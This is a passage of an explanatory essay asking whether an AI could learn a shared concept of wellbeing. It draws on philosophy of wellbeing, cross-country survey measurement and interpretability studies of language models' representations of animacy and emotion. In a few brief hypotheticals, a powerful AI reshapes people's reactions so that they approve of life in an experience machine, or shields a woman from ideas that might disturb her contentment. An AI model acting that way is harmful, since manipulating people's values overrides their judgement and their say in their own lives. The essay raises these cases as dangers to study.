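|---|---|---|---|
| Painful illness or hunger | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Contentment under oppression | Good | Depends on what she would want if she knew more | Bad in important ways |
| The machine | Better than her present life | Worse, unless she wants only the experiences | Probably worse |

Most philosophers reject life in the experience machine, but hedonists have a good reply. People get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so believing that real achievement matters may be useful even if only pleasure matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, the thought experiment does not justify dismissing hedonism quickly.

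For ordinary help, the choice between theories of wellbeing hardly matters. Illness makes people miserable, frustrates their plans and keeps them from their friends, so all three theorists would want to cure it. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova similarly hopes that good measures of child wellbeing, which are meant to capture whatever helps children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, will be acceptable under all the main theories.

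Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not how they feel. If so, whether economic growth promotes wellbeing depends on whether researchers measure life evaluations or feelings. Kahneman later took part in a reanalysis which found that most people's feelings keep improving with income, so better data can sometimes remove such a conflict. But no data could remove the conflict over the machine, because everyone already agrees about what it would do.

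Theories of wellbeing disagree most sharply about situations that nobody can yet create. A charity can do a great deal of good without deciding which theory is right, because it can't build Nozick's experience machine, and it can't easily give people new desires or make them content with almost nothing. A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to do all of these things, and each would be a great benefit on some theory and a disaster on another.

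### Mixed claims

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" and "courageous" are thick, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, while "good" and "wrong" are thin. Alexandrova regards wellbeing as thick. It is good to have, and someone who has it must also be reasonably healthy and not depressed or lonely.

She calls a scientific claim mixed if it is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing" is a mixed claim, because researchers can't test it until they have decided what to count as wellbeing. Their decision also limits what they can discover. For example, measuring life satisfaction rules out finding that a constant complainer is doing well, and measuring pleasant feelings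 rules out finding the same of a tormented artist.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that scientists could keep value judgements out of their work. On his approach, they would claim only that *if* wellbeing is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it. Alexandrova replies that they would still have to choose which definitions to study. People disagree about the ordinary definition even within one community, and the full range of definitions, which includes knowledge of God and states of meditation, is too large to study. Leaving the choice to philosophers would not solve the problem, she argues, because new value judgements keep coming up during the research. Someone studying divorce, for example, must decide whether to look only for loneliness soon afterwards or also for how people cope years later.

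An AI could work out what follows from hundreds of definitions of wellbeing, and so know more about wellbeing in Nagel's conditional sense than anyone alive. But it couldn't act on all of those definitions, because some would support putting Marta in the machine and others would rule it out.

Alexandrova doesn't think value judgements are arbitrary. Developmental psychologists came to believe that attachment is crucial for children because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans. This gives some support to the optimists, because a learner that knew more facts might also make better value judgements. But when a finding depends on a contested definition, Alexandrova wants the people affected to help choose it. Between 2010 and 2012, for instance, the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public what its measure of national wellbeing should include. In *Can the science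 of well-being be value free?* she argues that the science's legitimacy depends on making these judgements openly and inclusively, not on getting wellbeing "right". An AI could follow the same procedure, but it would need to care about people having a say as well as about their wellbeing.

### Whether evaluative words follow a pattern

A more radical obstacle, suggested by John McDowell in 1981, is that the things an evaluative word covers may share no pattern that anyone could see without the outlook of the people who use the word. Philosophers now call this idea shapelessness. Kind acts can include telling a friend the truth, keeping it from her, visiting her and leaving her alone. Someone given a long list of such acts, described without words like "kind" or "considerate", might not see why they belonged together or be able to tell whether the next act was kind.

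Jonathan Dancy holds the related view that no set of principles connects the natural features of an act with its moral status. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates the importance of outlook with a man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch many such dances without understanding why. If wellbeing is shapeless too, a learner couldn't find it by sorting lives according to income, health or brain activity.

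Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that nobody could learn such words if there were no pattern in how they are used. We each learn a word from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases mostly as other people do. The pattern may be complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games would still share a pattern, because each would have at least one feature from a list. They also point out that moral judgements respond to descriptive facts. People may think it was wrong to break a promise, change their minds when they learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when they learn that it also led to many more deaths.

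One of Tsu's objections, which he takes from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern simple enough for people to learn should be simple enough for someone to state, and nobody has stated it. Neural networks have made this objection much weaker, since they learn to recognise cats from examples even though nobody can write down the rule they use.

Another objection, which Dancy also makes, draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people learn categories. She found that people learn the features of typical examples, which not all members need share, so they recognise a robin as a bird more quickly than they do a penguin. This objection is more worrying for the optimists, because a learner that had learned the features of typical cases of wellbeing would be reliable about illness and hunger but might reach almost any verdict about the machine.

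Even if there is a pattern, two learners might find different ones. Tsu mentions the invented word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined by today and to things that look blue if examined later. Everything examined so far fits "grue" exactly as well as "green". Similarly, most of the lives an AI reads about would fit hedonism and its rivals about equally well, because people who enjoy themselves usually also have friends and get much of what they want.

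Shapelessness may be less of an obstacle to identifying wellbeing without value judgements than it seems. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature and doubts that it is unique to evaluative words. Psychologists can study pain even though the states we call pain may share no physical pattern.

McDowell thinks people can use evaluative words because they share a form of life, in which they find similar things funny, outrageous or forgivable. An AI trained on human writing would have an enormous amount of evidence about these reactions, so it could learn to use "wellbeing" as we do, even if the pattern in our use of the word is in our reactions and not in the lives we are judging. But a powerful agent could change our reactions. If it persuaded everyone that life in the machine was good, it could then correctly predict that people would call such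 a life good.

### Wellbeing as a self-sustaining network

Some philosophers think wellbeing is a real condition that science can investigate, in which case a capable learner might identify it much as it identifies species. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for Marta is what she would want her actual self to want if she had complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned perfectly about how to achieve her ends. What she would want depends on facts about her, and a capable AI might predict it better than she could. But the informed Marta would vividly understand thousands of other lives, and it isn't obvious that someone so changed would still be a good judge of what suits the actual Marta, who has known only her own life.

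Another approach draws on Richard Boyd's account of species as clusters of traits held together by causes. Michael Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, applies this idea to people's lives. He imagines a woman called Felicity, whose success at work makes her more confident and optimistic, which helps her succeed further. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and generous, and therefore a better friend. Bishop thinks her wellbeing consists of such self-sustaining networks of feelings, attitudes, traits and successes.

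Bishop has some evidence that these networks exist. In experiments, people in a good mood were more likely to start a conversation with a stranger. Another study found that outgoing people tended to have more positive feelings and greater life satisfaction ten years later. Bishop admits that critics could question any single link, but he thinks there is enough evidence that something like the whole network exists.

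On his theory, a person's wellbeing increases with the strength of her networks. A network is stronger the longer it would last and the wider the range of plausible environments it would survive. Fragments of networks also count, so a miserable man who enjoys a silent comedy is slightly better off for it.

Not every self-sustaining cycle is good. In *Feelin' Groovy*, Bishop gives the example of Scrooge, who keeps getting richer but takes no joy in it. Depression can also sustain itself, and Byrd (2019) uses causal networks to explain it as a form of ill-being. A learner that looked only for stable networks would find these cycles too. Bishop counts a network as positive if relatively many of its states feel good, lead to good feelings, or are things that the person or her culture values.

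This is the best answer to the objection. A learner can observe what people value without valuing it too, so it could apply Bishop's definition without making any value judgement of its own. It would also have a reason to discover these networks, because knowing about someone's friendships would help it predict her mood and her work. If Bishop is right, wellbeing is more like a species than the earlier example of two unreliable reports suggested.

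Marta's life is a difficult case for the theory. Her contentment, her family's affection and her pride in running the household may support one another. If so, her wellbeing is high on this theory, partly because the society that restricts her also values all three. Bishop could accept this. He argues that commonsense judgements about wellbeing conflict even among experts, so a theory should also be judged on how well it explains the psychological research. He even allows that wellbeing could turn out not to exist, like the aether that physicists once believed in.

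But psychologists could confirm that the networks exist without showing that an agent should make them as strong as possible. Bishop measures strength over a range of plausible environments, and a powerful agent could control which environments were plausible. It could make Marta's network very strong in his sense by keeping her from anything that might disturb it, including the idea that she could live differently.

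### Predicting the word and choosing a theory

An AI that had learned to use the word "wellbeing" as people do could predict that Nozick would refuse to enter the experience machine, and that the hedonist Roger Crisp would think two people with identical experiences equally well off even if one of them was in it. It could predict both views without deciding which was right. Learning more about what people think wouldn't necessarily settle that question, because people haven't settled it themselves. Surveys don't avoid this problem, since whoever writes the questions has to decide which aspects of a life to ask about.

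If the AI averaged the theories to avoid choosing between them, it would still have to make a value judgement about how to compare their scores. Suppose it gives each of the three a weight of one third, and scores putting Marta in the machine at +1,000 on hedonism and −10 on each of the others. The average is about +327, so it would put her in the machine even though two of the three theories count against doing so. Scoring the loss of her real friendships at −2,000 instead of −10 would reverse the decision.

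The AI could instead act only where the theories agree. It would still have much to do, because curing illness and ending hunger are good according to all of them, and it would have no reason to build the machine. But the concept of wellbeing does not require this restraint, so the AI would also have to care about not imposing a contested theory on people.

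## Measuring wellbeing with the same questions in different countries

Survey researchers mostly set aside the dispute between theories of wellbeing, ask people how their lives are going, and compare the answers. If the answers were related to each other in the same way in very different societies, wellbeing would look more like one thing that many learners could find. The largest recent attempt to check this is the Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities run with the polling company Gallup.

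### The Global Flourishing Study

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories on six continents. National samples ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States, and the researchers weighted them to represent each country's adults. The main index is the average of 12 answers on a scale from 0 to 10, with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The questions cover, for example, people's mental health, whether they understand their purpose in life, and how often they worry about safety, food or housing. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) had already tested the index in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico.

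Researchers disagree about whether financial security is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position and calculate the averages both ways:

| Country or territory | Without the two financial questions | With all 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1st (8.47) | 1st (8.10) |
| Israel | 4th (8.00) | 2nd (7.87) |
| Brazil | 9th (7.63) | 15th (7.02) |
| India | 12th (7.43) | 19th (6.87) |
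| Hong Kong | 16th (7.17) | 11th (7.12) |
| Sweden | 18th (7.04) | 13th (7.10) |
| Japan | 22nd (5.93) | 22nd (5.89) |

The two rankings of all 22 places have a rank correlation of 0.88, but a high correlation is to be expected because ten of the 12 questions are the same. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly change, but the middle changes a lot. With all 12 questions, the places ranked 11th to 17th score within 0.11 points of one another.

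Other surveys give a different picture of rich countries. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by a single question about life as a whole and usually puts the Nordic countries at the top. Finland ranked first in 2023, with 7.8 out of 10. VanderWeele and colleagues also found that many rich countries do well on financial security and on how people evaluate their lives, but often worse on meaning and relationships. Average scores for meaning were lower in countries with higher income per person.

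Even questions that sound alike can measure different things. The World Happiness Report asks people to imagine a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them, and to say which step they are on. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* compares this question with a plain one about life satisfaction, using data from the study's first wave. Answers to the plain question correlated more strongly with the wider index of flourishing.

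VanderWeele and colleagues include the state of a person's community in their definition of flourishing, but they leave it out of the index because cultures may agree less about what a good community or government is. They also leave out spiritual wellbeing, partly because the world's religions understand it differently. So some of the agreement between countries may come from asking only about things the researchers expected people to agree on.

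### Equal wellbeing, different answers

VanderWeele and colleagues warn readers not to treat these lists as rankings, because people may interpret the questions and the numbers differently. Suppose people in countries A and B are equally well off, and a perfect measure would give both an average of 7. People in A answer accurately, but people in B think it boastful to choose a high number, so they all take off one point. The survey would then give A an average of 7 and B an average of 6. In the middle of the Global Flourishing Study's list, a habit that changed a country's average by only a tenth of a point could move it several places.

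A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test for this by asking several questions on one topic and checking whether the answers are related to one another in the same way in each group. They distinguish three main levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure a single underlying quantity in every group. Metric invariance means that, for each question, a given rise in wellbeing also raises the answer by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance means that people with equal wellbeing also give equal answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can compare correlations across countries if metric invariance holds, but they need at least partial scalar invariance to compare averages.

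In *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), Swami, Stieger and colleagues ran these tests on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, the most widely used questionnaire of its type. Its five statements include "I am satisfied with my life". They surveyed 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages, mostly online. The table compares the results with those for the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire on how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life in the past two weeks. *Is the meaning of subjective well-being similar in Latin American countries?* tested the WHO-5 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

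| Level of invariance | Satisfaction With Life Scale, 65 nations | WHO-5, Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Held | Held |
| Metric | Held, narrowly | Held |
| Scalar | Failed | Held |

Scalar invariance failed by a wide margin. Requiring it lowered the life satisfaction model's score from 0.961 to 0.853 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, more than ten times the drop that Swami and colleagues were prepared to accept. All five statements worked the same way in only seven of the 72 national groups (some nations had more than one group because people answered in different languages). Scalar invariance also failed between language versions in all six countries where the researchers tested this, though it nearly held in Canada, China and India.

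Interviews suggest that people in different countries understand life satisfaction differently. In research that Swami and colleagues review, Germans discussing life satisfaction talked more about basic needs such as housing, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions such as a high income. Older men in Britain described it mainly as contentment, while older men in India connected it more with closeness to their families.

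Swami and colleagues could still compare the groups by requiring only some of the statements to work the same way everywhere, a standard called partial scalar invariance. Two statements, about being satisfied with life and about life being close to one's ideal, were stable enough to serve as anchors. All but three groups met the standard, and average satisfaction still differed greatly among those that did.

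The results from Latin America are better, but most of the countries there share a language, which makes the test easier. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* found that the five life satisfaction statements passed all three levels between groups within the Netherlands. People who share institutions and a language seem to use these questions much the same way. In *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, Cosma, Költő and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had yet found a version of the index that worked the same way for adolescents across countries, and set out to establish one for 15 European countries.

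Passing the test doesn't prove that two countries can be compared, because the test can only detect a habit that affects some questions more than others. If people in B took a point off only one answer out of five, that answer would look too low beside the other four, and the researchers would notice. If they took a point off every answer, the five would fit together just as they would if people in B really were less satisfied.

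Other evidence can help with such habits. Japan comes last in the Global Flourishing Study, and one explanation is that Japanese people tend to choose numbers in the middle of a scale. VanderWeele and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because Japan shows the same pattern on questions with only two possible answers. But modesty might keep people from answering yes as well as from choosing high numbers.

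Following the same people over time avoids part of the problem, since researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that adding mainland China brought the study's total to 207,919 people. About 62% of them answered again in the second wave and 54% in the third, and Gallup was collecting a fourth in 2026. But only 13% of the Hong Kong sample took part in the third wave, and people who missed the second tended to be younger and less educated. The later waves will therefore be better for learning what changes a person's answers than for deciding which country is happiest.

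### Happiness as harmony

A questionnaire can work the same way everywhere and still leave out something that matters to many people who answer it. Most happiness scales come from the United States or Europe, and their questions are about the person answering. The Japanese psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida designed the Interdependent Happiness Scale around relationships with others. Its questions include whether people feel that those around them are happy too, and whether they can do what they want without causing trouble for anyone.

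In *Happiness around the world*, Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave people in 63 countries both this Japanese scale and an American one on which people rate their own happiness. Answers to the American scale were more consistent with each other in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The consistency of answers to the Japanese scale didn't depend on this. Both scales were least reliable in Africa and the Middle East, so the American idea of happiness probably leaves out some of what people mean by happiness, even with harmony added.

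The two scales had many of the same correlates, so people who are happy in one sense are often happy in the other. But the same person can score differently on each. Someone who leaves a family business to become a musician might score higher on the American scale and lower on the Japanese one if her parents never forgave her. The Global Flourishing Study includes a question about whether people are content with their own relationships, which would capture some of her loss, but its index has no question about whether her parents are content.

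### What the answers agree with

One way to check whether people choose their wellbeing ratings at random is to compare those ratings with ones given by friends and relatives. In 2009 the psychologists Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined 44 samples and found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by someone who knew them well.

That is a solid correlation for psychology, but it is low for the natural latents theorem. The two yes-or-no reports of wellbeing in the earlier made-up example, each wrong 25% of the time, would have a correlation of only 0.25 if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.42 corresponds to reports that are each wrong about 18% of the time, and leaves about 0.67 bits of uncertainty about someone's wellbeing instead of 0.81. The theorem's limit would then be 1.34 bits, which is still too high to rule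 anything out. The theorem would guarantee something only if the error rate fell below about 11%. As in the earlier example, real errors are also unlikely to be independent.

People's later behaviour provides another check. Kaiser and Oswald's *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) used surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. In all three countries, people who were less satisfied with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the following year. For example, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of leaving it.

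Kaiser and Oswald also compared the satisfaction score with a set of facts that included income, employment, education and number of children. In nine of 12 comparisons, the score alone was a better predictor of people's actions than all these facts together. Most of the margins were tiny. In Germany, for example, the score explained 9.1% of the variation in moving house and the facts explained 8.9%. It is still remarkable that one number on an invented scale predicts behaviour as well as these facts do.

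Earlier studies had linked people's ratings of their lives to health, lifespan and later earnings. In one 20-year study, people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide. People who smiled more intensely in photographs also gave higher ratings about two years later. These results make it very likely that people's answers reflect something real about their lives, but they don't show that the answers reflect the same thing in every country. Kaiser and Oswald point out that nobody yet knows whether the pattern they found holds in poorer countries.

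### Whether the order of answers determines the average

Economists have a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone used the scale the same way. Many surveys ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The answers rank people by happiness but don't measure how far apart the options are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that a ranking is almost never enough to determine which of two groups is happier on average.

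Suppose three people in country A have happiness levels of 4, 5 and 6, and three people in country B have levels of 1, 5 and 8. The average is 5 in A and about 4.7 in B, so A seems happier. But if the numbers show only who is happier than whom, we could just as well square them all. The levels become 16, 25 and 36 in A, and 1, 25 and 64 in B. All six people are still in the same order, and each would give the same answer to the survey, but the average is now about 26 in A and 30 in B.

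Researchers often try to avoid the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and then estimating its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the answers. Bond and Lang showed that this doesn't work either. If H is happiness on the original scale and c is any positive number, then e^(cH) keeps everyone in the same order, and its average is

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Wider variation therefore raises the average on the new scale. For example, if group A has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and group B has μ = 0 and σ = 1.5, A has the higher average on the original scale. With c = 1, the averages become about 2.7 for A and 3.1 for B, and B overtakes A whenever c is greater than 0.8. If the happier group is the more varied one, a scale that stretches the bottom instead of the top can reverse the order. The order of the averages is certain to stay the same only when the two groups vary by exactly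 the same amount.

Bond and Lang used transformations of this type, which they considered plausible, to reverse the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. They also tested the assumption that different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

Comparing medians instead of averages solves part of the problem, because stretching a scale never changes who is in the middle. But a median doesn't reflect how badly off the worst-off are, and many people who care about wellbeing care most about them.

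The main reply is that some ways of stretching the scale are hard to believe. Squaring it makes the step from 9 to 10 more than six times as large as the step from 1 to 2. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the useful question is how close to equal the steps in people's answers are, since small departures may make no practical difference.

Kaiser and Oswald's results support this reply. If the steps near the top of the scale were much larger, we might expect people's chances of leaving a job or a partner to fall much faster between the top scores than between the bottom ones. But in most cases the chances fell in a nearly straight line as scores rose, and allowing for a curve improved the predictions very little. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use an invented scale as if it had real units.

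That conclusion also assumes that the chance of leaving falls in a straight line as real satisfaction rises. If actions and answers both followed matching curves as feelings changed, the graph would still be straight. Matching curves across four areas of life in three countries would be a strange coincidence, so scepticism about all such numbers seems too strong. But Kaiser and Oswald compared people with themselves in other years, and didn't test whether a 7 in Germany reflects the same satisfaction as a 7 in Australia.

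### Words for emotions in 2,474 languages

Surveys depend on translation, so it matters whether languages divide up feelings in the same way. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues searched 2,474 spoken languages for single words that cover more than one concept. Russian, for example, uses one word for "hand" and "arm", which suggests its speakers regard the two as closely related. If many languages in a family use the same word for two emotions, those emotions are probably close in meaning in that family.

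Languages differed widely in which emotions shared a word. Persian has a word that covers both grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. Language families that were geographically closer grouped emotions more similarly, which suggests that people borrowed these groupings from their neighbours or inherited them from shared ancestors.

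Every language family, however, separated emotions mainly by valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and by how much they arouse the body. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and arousing, while sadness is unpleasant but less arousing. These two dimensions are good candidates for something people share because of their bodies and not only their culture, but they fall far short of a concept of wellbeing. A learner that knew only how pleasant and arousing each feeling was could tell joy from grief, but not whether a life with some grief in it was going well.

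### Agreement about bad states, good states and priorities

People seem to agree most about what is bad. All the language families distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, and people in three countries tended to leave homes, jobs and partners that they rated badly. In the Global Flourishing Study, adults who remembered being abused as children reported lower flourishing wherever researchers asked about abuse (they didn't in Israel). So did those who had felt like outsiders growing up. This evidence is consistent but indirect, because none of these studies asked people to list what makes a life bad.

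The size of the harm still varies by country. Employed people scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people in the United States but only 0.09 higher in Kenya, and the Kenyan difference could be due to chance. An AI that learned from American data how much unemployment hurts could be right that it is rarely good for people but greatly overestimate the harm in Kenya.

People agree less about good states, and a country can have few bad states without having many good ones. Poland's best results were on measures such as depression, anxiety and suffering, and its worst were on showing love, helping others and volunteering. The Philippines did relatively well on love and relatively badly on depression and anxiety. Japan had the lowest score of all 22 places on 20 of the study's 47 indicators, including hope and gratitude, but it did relatively well on pain and worry. How someone ranks these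 countries would depend on whether they think a good life is mainly a calm one or mainly a loving one.

The least settled question is how to weigh the parts against each other. Going by the published averages, Sweden scored about 7.4 on the two financial questions and Brazil about 4.0, while Brazil was ahead by 0.59 points on the other ten. Brazil ranks higher overall if the financial questions count for less than about 15% of the total, and Sweden does if they count for more. Weighting all 12 questions equally gives the financial ones 17%, which puts Sweden ahead, so the ranking depends on a weighting that nobody chose with either country in mind.

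Researchers could ask people for the weights. Padgett and colleagues report a short survey, between the first two waves, of how much people valued each part of flourishing. An AI could learn from such answers which weights people in each country would choose. But a score of 7 would mean different things in Sweden and Brazil if the AI used each country's own weights. Using one set for everyone would overrule the priorities of some of the people it was trying to help.

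## How language models represent people, feelings and harm

Language models learn from text in which people describe one another, complain, grieve and argue about what makes a life good. A model could repeat such text convincingly without using any concept of wellbeing to decide what to do, so its answers alone are weak evidence about the concepts it relies on. Researchers can get better evidence by measuring and altering its internal activity.

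### How researchers find a concept

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of its layers, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from these lists. The simplest kind calculates a score for each token:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's list of numbers, w is a list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. To get w · x, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the model's space of internal activity, and the score is high when the activity lies far along that direction. Researchers can also find a direction without training a probe, by averaging the activity over texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't.

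Either method can pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a writing style. To guard against this, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes for ten values, including curiosity and equality, on abstract descriptions of each value, then tested them on stories about particular events. A probe for curiosity should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering a hidden diary, even if the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probes generally responded more strongly to stories about the value they were trained on than to stories about the others. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote and scored the training texts, so the probes detect GPT-4o's version of each value.

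A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains information about a concept, but the model might not use that information. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activity while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so a good experiment also includes pushes of the same size in random directions.

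Researchers may also want to know which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that can produce most of a behaviour by itself. To find one, they copy activity from one run of the model into another, much as they did with the maze-solving network.

### Sentences that need a person

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four small models that anyone can download handle animacy, which is roughly whether something is alive or can act intentionally. They used 9,532 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should probably continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which needs one like "storm". For each sentence, they compared a model's average score for at least 400 nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", with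 its average score for a similar number of nouns for things and events.

The models preferred the right type of noun for both sentences in 45–50% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Punzo and colleagues looked for circuits only in the pairs where a model succeeded, so the circuits don't explain its failures.

They ran the "flooded" type of sentence, but replaced the activity on selected connections with activity from the "inspected" type. Then they measured how far this moved the model towards preferring people:

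faithfulness = (patched − flooded) / (inspected − flooded)

Each term is the model's preference for people over things. Suppose the preference is +2 for "inspected", −2 for "flooded", and +1.4 for "flooded" after the replacement. Faithfulness is then (1.4 + 2) / (2 + 2), or 0.85, the level the researchers required of a circuit. Qwen 3 reached it with 1.74% of its connections, while the other models needed 7–13%.

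These circuits are larger than those found for tasks such as comparing numbers, but each depends heavily on a few connections. When Punzo and colleagues removed the 20 most important connections, faithfulness fell below 0.1 in every model. Removing 20 random connections had no comparable effect.

The circuits were less reliable on related tasks. The table shows how often each one still preferred the right type of word after the researchers changed the sentences, the possible answers, or both:

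| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, names instead of nouns | New sentences and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% |

With both changes, the complete models still got 84–94% right, so they must have used connections outside the circuits. A developer who wanted to attach an AI's care to people couldn't just find this circuit and build on it. Larger models might keep more of the processing inside one circuit, but nobody has shown that for animacy.

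It is also unclear which concept the circuits track. The animate nouns all referred to people, and the comparison included no animals, so the models may have been distinguishing human agents from impersonal causes. That distinction is closer to "person" than to "living thing", but the test had no borderline cases that could separate these concepts. Punzo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models adjusted when a text presented a normally inanimate thing as alive. This flexibility is useful for understanding fairy tales, but it suggests that a model's concept depends partly on a thing's role in the text, regardless of what it is made of.

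### How people and models rate the same words

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* whether people and models organise word meanings in the same way. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including space, time, animacy, emotion and socialness (how much a word has to do with relations between people). For example, the human raters gave "father" the highest possible rating for animacy and gave "marriage" their highest average rating for socialness.

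The larger models' ratings were closer to human ratings overall and on eight of the ten dimensions. On the other two, emotion and animacy, agreement didn't reliably improve with size. Agreement there wasn't necessarily poor, because GPT-3.5 may already have done well, leaving little room to improve.

The researchers also recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. A listener's activity partly tracks the speaker's, and they tested how well the word ratings predicted this link. Ratings from every model predicted it about as well as human ratings did. But when Hong and colleagues looked at how each dimension contributed, the models' pattern for animacy was the furthest from the human one, and emotion showed the least overlap.

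They list socialness as the other large gap, but the evidence for it is thinner. Only the socialness ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained any of the listeners' brain activity that human ratings hadn't. By the same measure, no model's animacy ratings added anything, so even the animacy gap depends on how one measures it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that some meanings depend on bodily and social experience, which text can only partly replace. That may be right, but they compared the models' answers, not their internal activity. A model could represent emotion much as people do and still use a rating scale differently from a group of people in their twenties. Each model also rated words one at a time, without the stories they came from. Even GPT-4.1 is far behind the leading models of late 2026. The result is still a reason for caution, because animacy, emotion and socialness matter more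 to the concepts of person and wellbeing than space or time does.

### Whose feelings a model represents

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for emotions in the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions.

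These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active, even though the user still said they felt great. The model's activity therefore reflected the danger to the user as well as the feeling they expressed. This is encouraging for wellbeing, since how people feel at the moment is often a poor guide to how they are doing.

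The directions differ mainly in pleasantness and then in arousal, as emotion words do across the world's language families. Their correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this structure surprising, because even much simpler models of word meaning might show it.

To find out whose emotions the model was representing, the researchers generated conversations between a human and an AI assistant and varied the two speakers' emotions independently, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then calculated separate directions for each speaker's emotions during each speaker's turns.

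The model had one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant. If a user writes an angry message and the assistant answers calmly, the first set represents the user's anger during the message. During the reply, it represents the assistant's calm, and the second set represents the user's anger.

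The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The directions derived from the original stories about fictional characters also resembled those for the present speaker. So the same representation can apply to a real user, an invented character and the assistant.

The emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than staying active for as long as someone has the feeling. If a text says that a friend is calm, the "calm" direction becomes active again when the text later refers to her. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe that would follow a character's emotion continuously, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The probe did well on conversations like those it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to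 passages with little emotional content. They think the model may look up a character's emotional state when needed instead of keeping it active.

This is an efficient way to predict text, since anger affects what people say in much the same way in novels and in emails. But if training attached an AI's care to the direction for sadness, that direction would not distinguish a grieving user from a grieving character in a story the user had asked for. The model may well represent that difference somewhere else, and its care would have to involve that representation too to tell them apart.

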